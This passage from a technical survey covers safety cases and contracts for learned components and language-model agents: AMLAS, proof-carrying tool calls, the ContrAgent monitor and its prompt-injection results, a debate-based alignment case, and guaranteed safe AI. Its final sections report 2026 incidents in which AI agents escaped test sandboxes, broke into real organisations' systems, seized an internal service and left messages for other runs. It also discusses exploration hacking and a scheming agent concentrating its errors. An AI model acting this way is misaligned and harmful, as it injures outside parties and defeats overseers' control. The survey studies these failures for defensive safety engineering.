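### From system requirements to the network: AMLAS

These methods can show what a particular system needs from its network, but engineers also need a process for agreeing on requirements and recording them in the safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), describes one. Its first stage produces something close to an assume-guarantee contract, although AMLAS does not use such contracts. Engineers derive the learned component's safety requirements from those of the whole system and from descriptions of the system's design, its operating environment and the component. The derived requirements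 act as the component's guarantee, and the description of the environment acts as its assumption.

In one AMLAS example, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 m away. A second stage turns this into measurable requirements. For example, the component must locate a feature to within 5 pixels and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in all the specified lighting and whatever their pose.

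Experts then review these requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and check whether it is safe. This step corresponds to the correctness condition of a perception contract. Testing the trained network on images its developers have not used corresponds to conformance.

The guidance does not explain how to derive a figure such as 0.93. A single accuracy figure also gives every error equal weight, though Hawkins and colleagues themselves note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less serious than misreading it as 70 mph. For systems simple enough to model, a derived condition like TaxiNet's would be a better source of requirements because it separates harmless errors from dangerous ones.

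The description of the environment also determines which data engineers collect. AMLAS requires them to specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. If a car will drive at all hours, for example, the images should include sunlight, cloud, headlights on country roads and street lighting in towns. These requirements divide the vague claim that the test images represent deployment into smaller claims that someone can check. In the data used to train a model for detecting kidney failure, 93.6% of the patients were men. Checking the data against a requirement for balance would have revealed this before anyone measured the model's accuracy.

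Developers also have to pass information from the component back to the system. If they assume good light, they must add this to the description of the environment or turn it into a new safety requirement. The system must then monitor the light and respond when it fades. In AMLAS's example, the car hands control to a human driver, but the driverless taxi would have to reach a minimal risk condition.

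The safety argument for the component assumes that the system's engineers have given it the right requirements. Hawkins and colleagues say that the safety case for the whole system should support this assumption with argument and evidence, so what one team assumes becomes a claim that another team has to defend. The component's argument also contains the goals that the test platform and test environment sufficiently represent those in operation, and that the assumptions behind any formal verification are valid. AMLAS includes both goals in its argument pattern but leaves them undeveloped, so the carmaker has to find its own argument for each.

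## Contracts around language-model agents

A *language-model agent* is much harder to test than the taxi's camera network, which estimates one quantity that engineers can compare with a surveyed distance. The agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads text, decides what to do next and calls software tools, for example to send an email or pay a bill. No formula separates the agent's good decisions from its bad ones, and its maker can replace the model at any time. Text the agent reads while working can also redirect it, an attack known as *prompt injection*. If the agent belongs to another company, its user cannot inspect it, and it may favour that company's interests.

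Recent work therefore leaves the model unverified and puts the contract around its actions. A tool call has a name and arguments, which an ordinary program can check before the call runs. The guarantee then doesn't depend on why the agent made the call, just as the braking proof doesn't depend on why the driver is heading for the obstacle. But the guarantee covers only actions taken through the tools, so someone has to show that the agent has no other way to act.

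### A proof for every tool call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026, preprint version 0.1) proposes running the agent inside a program called the Airlock, which controls all its tools. With each call, the agent must provide a machine-checkable proof that the call respects a formal contract. The Airlock performs the call if the proof is correct, and otherwise runs nothing and returns an error message. Finding a proof may be hard, but that is left to the agent, which nobody has to trust because the Airlock can easily check the proof.

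Their example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Three clauses must hold at every moment:

- Spending commitments, including fees, total at most €2,000.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The ratings come from a language model and prompt that both parties fix when they sign. The Airlock also holds €300 as the agency's payment. It releases the money when the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa is granted, and refunds it if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

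In an example session, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no rating. The hotel is then rated 5, and asking again returns the same recorded rating, so the agent books a different hotel, rated 8, for €900. Later an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unapproved address, and the Airlock rejects the resulting call too. The Airlock detects neither the commission nor the deception, because it checks only whether the clauses hold.

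The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove. For a tool with input i, the statement is that every state s that fits what the agent can see and satisfies the clauses C also satisfies

(∃s′ D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (∀s′ D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′))

Here D is a model of the tool, and D(i, s, s′) means that a call starting in state s may pass through or end in state s′. The first part requires the model to allow at least one such state, and the second requires the clauses to hold in all of them. Without the first part, the agent could "prove" a call that the model does not cover, so each proof includes a check against vacuous satisfaction. Since the world may change while the agent looks for a proof, the full statement also covers the states that the system could reach in the meantime.

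This allows more than a fixed rule would. A rule that caps each night at €600 keeps the trip within the €2,000 budget but rejects one night at €900 followed by two at €500, which is also within budget. The agent can book those nights if it proves at each step that the total stays within the budget.

### Seven assumptions and a theorem

| Assumption | What it requires | In the travel example |
|---|---|---|
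| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs | No proof that an unrated hotel has a 7 gets through |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state that the real tool can reach | The booking model includes rejections and requests that time out |
| Control routine | The contract starts only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and they keep holding between calls | The Airlock has the passport and the €300 before it starts |
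| Execution loop | The Airlock runs exactly the call whose proof it checked, once and in time | The amount does not change between the check and the booking |
| Fidelity | The Airlock's record remains a valid description of the world | Actual charges stay within the recorded commitments |
| Adequacy | Any world that a compliant record describes is safe | Limiting the recorded commitments also limits the actual charges |
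| Isolation | The agent acts only through calls that the Airlock runs | The agent cannot pay anyone directly |

The control routine is necessary because conditions can move towards a breach while the agent does nothing. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs computing jobs on a budget. Suppose the budget is €1,000, the running jobs cost up to €2 a minute, and stopping them takes up to 5 minutes. If the routine checks the bill every 10 minutes, it must stop the jobs at any check where the bill is above €970, because they could add €20 before the next check and another €10 during the shutdown. The braking car's 46 m trigger follows the same reasoning.

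Fidelity and adequacy connect the record to the world. Let w be the state of the world and s the state in the Airlock's record, and let ρ(w, s) mean that s is a valid description of w. Fidelity requires ρ to hold when the contract starts and to remain true throughout every operation. Adequacy requires

ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⇒ Safe(w)

where Safe is the protection that the parties want in the world. This has the same form as Zave and Jackson's W, S ⊢ R, which the paper cites.

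The world-safety theorem states that, under the first six assumptions, Safe(w) holds from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The proof is by induction on operations. The control routine starts the contract in a compliant state that describes the world. For each later operation, a checked proof or the routine's own certificate ensures that the clauses still hold, and fidelity ensures that the state still describes the world. Adequacy then implies safety. The theorem does not guarantee that the family gets its trip, because an agent that finds no proofs books nothing.

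Isolation makes the other assumptions easier to support. Without it, every tool's model would have to cover whatever an agent might do while the tool runs. If this included a breach, no call would have a proof, and the system would be safe but useless. If the agent could change the world without changing the record, fidelity would fail. With isolation, engineers can study each tool with no agent running, and their results apply to every agent. The family could switch to another agent without repeating that work, whereas the carmaker must retest its perception contract whenever it retrains the camera network.

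Ciliberto and colleagues have also formalised the framework in the proof assistant Lean 4. They describe a repository of definitions and checked proofs that identifies the corresponding results in the paper. The paper doesn't list which theorems the repository covers, so a reader would need to check before citing the world-safety theorem as machine-checked. Lean can check what follows if a payment company respects its limits, but not whether the company does so.

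### Modules and the people who answer for them

Ciliberto and colleagues package tools into *capability modules* so that each contract doesn't have to be written from scratch. A module contains the tools, their models, a record, its intended meaning in the world, and guarantees that hold under stated conditions.

In the payment module, the Airlock keeps the account's credentials and a ledger. It first records a spending limit in the ledger and only then asks the payment provider to issue a payment instruction with that limit. Let r be the recorded limit for an instruction, u the limit that the provider issues, and a the amount charged. The module maintains

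a ≤ u ≤ r

for every instruction. If the recorded limits add up to at most €2,000, so do the charges, which proves adequacy for the budget by arithmetic. The order of the steps matters, because an instruction issued before its entry could produce a charge that the ledger does not cover.

The second inequality depends on the Airlock's code and on who has the credentials, while the first depends on the provider, which neither party controls. Suppose the bookings have limits totalling €1,900 and the provider tolerates charges 10% above a limit. The family could then pay €2,090 even if the Airlock checked every proof correctly. Ciliberto and colleagues fix this by recording the limit plus the tolerance.

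They describe two other kinds of module. One records a service's replies, assuming that the service sends only permitted replies and that the Airlock authenticates and stores them correctly. The other relies on a service to maintain something, as when a mail server keeps messages until the agent has processed them. Many real modules combine these patterns. A booking module, for example, needs authentic confirmations and needs hotels to hold the rooms reserved.

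Guarantees for separate modules still hold in a combined contract if running one module's tool changes the others only in ways they already allow for while idle. This condition resembles the one in Jones's rely-guarantee method. In the braking car, it would have required checking whether the brake pump affects the distance sensor. Whoever writes the combined contract must still prove adequacy for the whole contract and show that its control routine works.

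The parties record how they deal with each remaining condition: by proving it, making someone responsible for it, reducing the risk through tests or monitoring, or accepting the risk. In the payment module, the developer can prove that the code records before it pays, the Airlock's operator can take responsibility for access to the credentials, and the provider can take responsibility for its limits. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a promise to take responsibility for a failure does not replace evidence that the service respects its limits. A refund guarantee from the provider would support a claim about who bears the loss, but the claim that charges stay within their limits would need separate evidence.

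### Fidelity, adequacy and isolation as claims

The paper includes an illustrative assurance case for the framework. For the travel contract, a safety case would need at least these claims:

| Assumption | Claim | Evidence | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Charges never exceed the limits in the ledger | Proof about the payment code; access records; tests of the provider with fees and late charges | Developer, Airlock operator, payment provider |
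| Fidelity | Hotels hold every room for which the record contains an unexpired confirmation | Hotels' terms; records of cancelled bookings | Booking service, hotels |
| Fidelity | The record lists everyone who has received the passport | Review of every tool that can read it | Developer, Airlock operator |
| Adequacy | A trip that meets the goal and clauses is one that the family wants | Review of sample trips that satisfy the contract; tests of the rating model on borderline hotels | The family, with the contract's author |
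| Isolation | The agent can affect the world only through calls that the Airlock runs | Review of network access and credentials; tests of the sandbox; verification of the software that is running | Airlock operator, outside testers |

Isolation also has to cover where the language model runs. If it runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent sees. The travel contract hides the passport's contents from the agent but not the emails, so the parties have to decide whether the company may read them.

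Ciliberto and colleagues prove what follows from the seven assumptions and the modules' conditions. For an actual trip, the assumptions are claims. Engineers can prove some of them, such as the one about the order of steps in the payment code, but the claims about hotels and payment companies are residual assumptions.

Adequacy is the weakest of the seven in this example. The published goal requires a booking for each night but does not restrict where the hotels are, so three nights in the wrong town would satisfy it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest having software search for unwanted outcomes like this that still meet the goal, and show them to the parties before they sign. They have not tested this, and in their own assurance case they accept the risk that the chosen protection is incomplete.

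Doubts about fidelity can also become doubts about adequacy. Suppose hotels cancel 1 in 200 confirmed rooms. The claim that hotels hold every confirmed room is then false, and up to 1.5% of trips with three separate bookings would lose a room. The author can repair the claim by letting the record mean only that a hotel issued a confirmation, which remains true after a cancellation. But a confirmation in the record then no longer establishes that the family has a room, so there is now as much doubt about adequacy as there was about fidelity.

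Isolation has better evidence because testers can try to refute it, but its failure would do more damage. One gap in the sandbox could make coverage and fidelity false for every clause at once, and incidents at AI laboratories in 2026 showed that such gaps occur.

### A separate verdict for failed assumptions

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use ordinary assume-guarantee contracts and require no proofs from the agent. In their system, ContrAgent, the component is the agent, and its environment includes users' messages, tool results and permissions. A contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. ContrAgent turns each contract into two automata, one for the assumption and one for the guarantee, and updates both at every step.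 The contract then has one of three values:

- *Idle*, if the assumption has failed and no later event could repair it.
- *Fail*, if the guarantee has failed in this way and the assumption has not.
- *Active* in all other cases.

ContrAgent reports a false assumption separately rather than counting the contract as satisfied, so an operator can tell whether to investigate the agent or its environment. When it supervises a running agent, it blocks any event that would violate the assumption or the guarantee. Blocking works better for an agent than for a car, because a refund can usually wait while someone restores the policy service. However, blocking a tool's result does not undo what the tool has already done.

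The assumptions can cover only what ContrAgent observes. It can check that an authorisation arrived in the right form, but not whether the person who gave it had the right customer in mind.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks. In SOPBench, agents in seven customer-service settings have to follow written procedures, some of which forbid what the customer wants. The results for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, were:

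| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With a weaker model, written instructions blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This supports leaving the model out of the safety argument. But the rate was lower when Xiao and colleagues applied the same contracts to 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models. The contracts caught about 75% of all the runs and only 55% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Correcting the most influential observation raised the overall rate by just 0.3 percentage points, so Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules missing from the contracts, which was also the main problem with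 Ariane 5.

The second benchmark, AgentDojo, tests prompt injection. In recorded runs of 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. Most of the remaining attacks involved no malicious tool call, so a contract on tool calls could not have stopped them. Xiao and colleagues wrote the contracts without knowledge of the attacks, but used the benchmark's reference solutions to decide which recipients were legitimate. A real deployment has no reference solutions, so the rate there would probably be higher than 5.3%. A version that learned from the attacks reached 1.7%, but it was tested on those same attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would stop new ones.

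ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe sessions in R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded agent sessions, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Violation counts need interpretation, as results on the fourth benchmark, τ²-bench, show. Claude 3.7 solved 25–60% of the tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it broke a rule in at least one attempt at every task. Nearly all its successful runs broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks solved in all four attempts without a violation rises from 0% to 59%, 26% and 19%, depending on the domain. A safety case would have to explain which of these rules prevent harm.

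The main results do not include how often an assumption failed, so they are evidence about blocking bad calls, not about the separate verdict. The paper is a preprint. Two of its three authors list Sponsio Labs as an affiliation, and the code derives from that company's software, so independent replication would be valuable.

### Combining the layers

ContrAgent's guarantee covers only what appears in the record of tool calls. Xiao and colleagues trust the surrounding software to report events faithfully and treat protecting that reporting as out of scope. Ciliberto and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and require proofs about everything a call might do, but they have not yet measured whether agents can find such proofs in time or what resources this would take. According to their survey of related work, two other systems from 2026, FORGE and Alignment Contracts, also depend on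 events being observed correctly and on the agent being unable to bypass the check.

The two approaches could form layers, each with its own contract and evidence. A sandbox would guarantee isolation, which the Airlock assumes. A monitor like ContrAgent could check whether a booking service's replies match the requested dates and prices, which would detect some violations of the assumption that the service sends only permitted replies. Specialists could then review each layer separately. But the layers would not be independent if they all read the same record of events. A false entry could cause errors in both the monitor and the Airlock, much as one out-of-range value stopped both inertial units on Ariane 5.

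## Safety cases for frontier AI that contain a proven part

The Airlock and ContrAgent limit what a finished agent can do through its tools. Developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, also have to decide whether they can safely train and test a model before anyone knows what it can do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that these developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and presents safety cases as one way to do this.

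*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that several companies had by then promised safety cases or similar documents for future models that cross certain capability thresholds. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of companies' 2025 plans, quotes a commitment to an "affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explain how the developer has reduced them to acceptable levels.

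In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for the results of its actions. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an "aspirational north star" because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

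*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure for approving a training run. After the training team writes the safety case, a colleague looks for holes in the argument and separately assesses the risk in a dissent report, to which the team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. The approval is conditional, as a proof is conditional on its assumptions. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

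The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, so an approved run does not establish that the finished product is safe. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, is unsure that the guidelines would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would be far better than current practice. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise alignment safety cases more generally for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. The review of DeepMind's scheming case found one such departure, a missing description of the environment.

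### Where a proof could fit

OpenAI's guidelines divide the technical safeguards into alignment training, containment and monitoring. They rely mainly on reviews, tests and alarms, but each safeguard could contain a proven part.

| Safeguard | What someone could prove | Claims needed around the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | In an idealised training game, honest answers earn the highest reward | Training found this way of playing; the judges reward true answers |
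| Containment | The operating system's kernel keeps the sandboxes apart | No shared service connects them; the hardware behaves as the model predicts |
| Monitoring | The run pauses if nobody acknowledges an alarm in time | Dangerous actions trigger an alarm; the monitor receives a complete record |

Proofs for containment and monitoring would be about ordinary software with an exact specification, like the seL4 proofs, but a proof about alignment training has to connect to the model's own behaviour.

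### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch an argument that an AI system will not cause severe harm even though it is capable of doing so. Their hypothetical system is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

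People may be unable to judge such an agent's work reliably, so the developers train it through *debate*. Two AI players argue about an answer, a judge decides between them, and training rewards the players based on that decision. In Buhl and colleagues' version, a *prover* breaks the answer into subclaims and an *estimator* assigns a probability to each.

Ideally, judges would examine every argument and counterargument. If each claim had ten subclaims and the argument tree were six levels deep, they would have to assess a million endpoints. A debate follows a single path through the tree, which can be enough if the players choose the path well.

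The sketch needs two proofs. The first would show that when both players play almost as well as possible, a debate gives nearly the same answer as the full examination. The main obstacle is an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither player can find in a practical amount of time. Buhl and colleagues were optimistic that their protocol, still unpublished when they wrote, would overcome this, but they listed it as an open question. The second proof would show that such players can exist with realistic computing power. An older theorem about debate assumed unlimited computing power.

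Together with claims about the judges, these results would guarantee that the agent errs in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. To apply the guarantee to a trained model in use, the safety case needs these assumptions:

- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither player could do much better by playing differently.
- The full examination would usually give true answers, and small changes in the probabilities would not alter them.
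- Human judges make few systematic errors, and the AI model that stands in for them during training copies their judgement faithfully.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
- The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The evidence for the first assumption is weak. Developers can observe that further training brings little improvement, but this would also happen if the model deliberately avoided a winning strategy so that training would not reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking*. They want an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards, but they do not know how to obtain one and consider this a major gap. One idea is to keep the prover fixed and train the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the prover was probably not exploration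 hacking. It is also uncertain whether training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time, because the available result concerns much simpler games.

The sketch has no evidence yet for the second assumption, that small changes leave the answers unaffected. If a conclusion flips when the probability of one subclaim moves from 0.50 to 0.51, for example, the protocol gives no answer to the question, so a failure of this assumption would make the agent less useful but not less safe. A more dangerous flaw is that a player could use the same word in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees only an endpoint might not notice.

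Developers could test human judges on mathematics problems with known answers, but the results may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. Earlier experiments found that debate helps when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, but so far this has not carried over to debaters with little or no such advantage.

The last assumption depends on how much harm a single decision can do. Let ρ be the greatest loss from one decision, k the number of decisions before the next retraining, and T the total number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound on the total loss, compared with an aligned system, that is proportional to

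ρk√T + ρε′T

When the bound is averaged over all decisions, the first term shrinks as T grows, but the second stays at ρε′. The bound is therefore useful only if ρ is small, and the theorems about debate cannot establish that. If the agent could leave the data centre, a single decision might do enormous harm.

Buhl and colleagues also propose estimating how many bad actions successful sabotage would require. Suppose it takes 30, the agent performs 10,000 actions per run, and ε is 0.1%. The agent then makes at most 10 errors per run on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is about 1 in 4 million. But an average of 10 also allows 30 errors in every third run and none in the others, and a scheming agent would have reason to concentrate its errors like this. Without independence, guaranteeing that the chance is at most 1 in a million would require an average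 error rate of 3 in a billion. Retraining can make such a burst harder to repeat, but it only helps after the burst has begun.

The open problems fall into five areas: better debate protocols, experiments on how well debate works, exploration hacking, deployments in which a few errors could be disastrous, and how far honest answers lead to safe actions. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

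A sceptic could object that we can learn little about a trained neural network from a theorem about ideal players. Buhl and colleagues reply, in effect, that the theorem makes the remaining question more precise. Developers only have to show that the model is not giving up substantial reward, rather than define or detect scheming in general. This is an advantage for research, but developers still have to show it in a safety case.

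### A world model as an assumption

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes proving things about an AI system's effects on the world. A "guaranteed safe" system has a quantitative guarantee based on three parts:

- A *world model* describes how the system's environment behaves.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. It may produce a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

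Let M be the runs possible with the AI system in place, W the runs that the world model allows, and S the runs that the specification accepts. A proof then establishes

M ∩ W ⊆ S

so W acts as the assumption in a contract and S as the guarantee. The safety case still has to show that whatever can really happen lies inside W. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include all relevant future effects and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. As with the braking proof for wet roads, this makes the assumption more plausible but restricts what the system may do.

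Their definition also permits several world models with different probabilities. This makes the uncertainty visible but does not remove the assumption. If pᵢ is the probability that model i is adequate, βᵢ the verifier's bound on the chance of a violation in that model, and p₀ the probability that no model is adequate, then

P(violation) ≤ p₁β₁ + … + pₙβₙ + p₀

Suppose developers assign 90% probability to a model with a bound of 1 in a million, 9% to a model with a bound of 1 in 1,000, and 1% to both models being wrong. If failure is treated as certain when both are wrong, the total is about 1.01%. About 99% of that comes from the last term, so a better verifier would hardly change the result.

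The most serious objection is that whether a general assistant causes harm depends on what millions of people do with its answers, and nobody has a reliable model of that. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model need not be complete, because how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on how the system is used. This reply is convincing for narrow tasks. The later Proof-Carrying Contracts, for example, replaces a model of the world with models of a few tools. The reply is much less convincing for a general assistant with a specification such as "causes no serious harm", because almost anything could be relevant.

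A capable system may also find the places where the world model is wrong. If it searches for actions that score well in the model, it may choose one because the model leaves out a harmful effect. Including more possibilities in W makes such gaps rarer, and monitoring the assumptions can reveal some of them during operation, but neither method helps with an effect that nobody has thought to model or measure.

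### Two test environments that were not isolated

The debate sketch depends on a sealed data centre, and a world model for a contained system would assume that the system has no unknown way out. Two incidents in 2026 show how this assumption can fail.

When Anthropic tests how well its models can attack computer systems, it switches off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", which is in effect a contract in ordinary language.

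Anthropic assumed that the test environments it ran with a partner company had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. In six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. The earliest incident was in April, and the false assumption went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and had identified all three organisations by the next day. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected the activity.

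The same assumption weakened another safeguard, the models' safety training. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so the models mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but another continued. It would therefore have been wrong to multiply the chance of a containment failure by the chance of harmful behaviour as if the two were independent.

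OpenAI's test environment failed in a different way. Its sandboxes were supposed to prevent uncontrolled internet access, but agents could obtain software packages through a shared internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in this service and reached the internet from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after the first access.

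Agents had already reached the internet through the same service by 26 May, and an internal team observed disallowed internet access around then. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and advised that the test run did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff took the service offline after discovering that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day.

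Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The account of May and June comes mainly from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only events from 7 to 13 July.

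The OpenAI incident is also relevant to the debate sketch's assumption that separate runs cannot coordinate, because agents in different runs left messages for each other in the shared service. In the earlier numerical example, ten runs working together would make up to 100 errors on average, far more than the 30 needed for sabotage. Resetting the data centre prevents such coordination only if it erases everything one run could leave for the next.

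### Would a written contract have helped?

A contract between Anthropic and its partner would probably have helped if it had made one of them responsible for showing that no test machine could reach the internet. An engineer could easily have checked this by trying to open an outside connection from every machine before the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that careful validation of all internet access paths could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. But the assumption was already written in the instructions to the models, and nobody had verified it. As Garlington argued about Ariane 5, writing the clause is only one of the necessary steps.

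OpenAI's initial failure would have been harder to prevent. A simple connection test could have passed, because the agents got out through flaws they first had to discover. This assumption also differs from "the road is dry", because the component can search for ways to make it false. A sandbox's security depends on the capability of the model inside it, so the clause should name the model. Tests with a weaker model cannot discharge the clause for a stronger one, just as flights on Ariane 4 could not show that the inertial units were safe on Ariane 5.

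From late May, however, a contract could have made a difference. If OpenAI's safety case had treated any unauthorised connection as refuting the isolation claim, and had required a pause in all tests that relied on that claim, the internal team's observation would have triggered a pause about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This is conjecture, because staff might have ignored the rule or resumed testing too early. But the rule would have meant that on-call staff looking at a single test run did not have to decide whether to pause.

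Evidence gathered after a repair also matters. In September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI also used AI agents to search for weaknesses in the few connected services it had kept for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws giving limited internet access in almost every one. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the stronger containment that followed, including offline environments and several layers of isolation.

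OpenAI now concludes that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it also monitors its models. Monitoring can provide a second contract with the weaker assumption that the company can detect and stop dangerous actions even if an agent escapes. But the monitor must not depend on the same isolation, because both safeguards fail if an agent that leaves its sandbox can also alter the monitor's records. The September guidelines address part of this problem by recommending tamper-proof storage for records of agents' actions.
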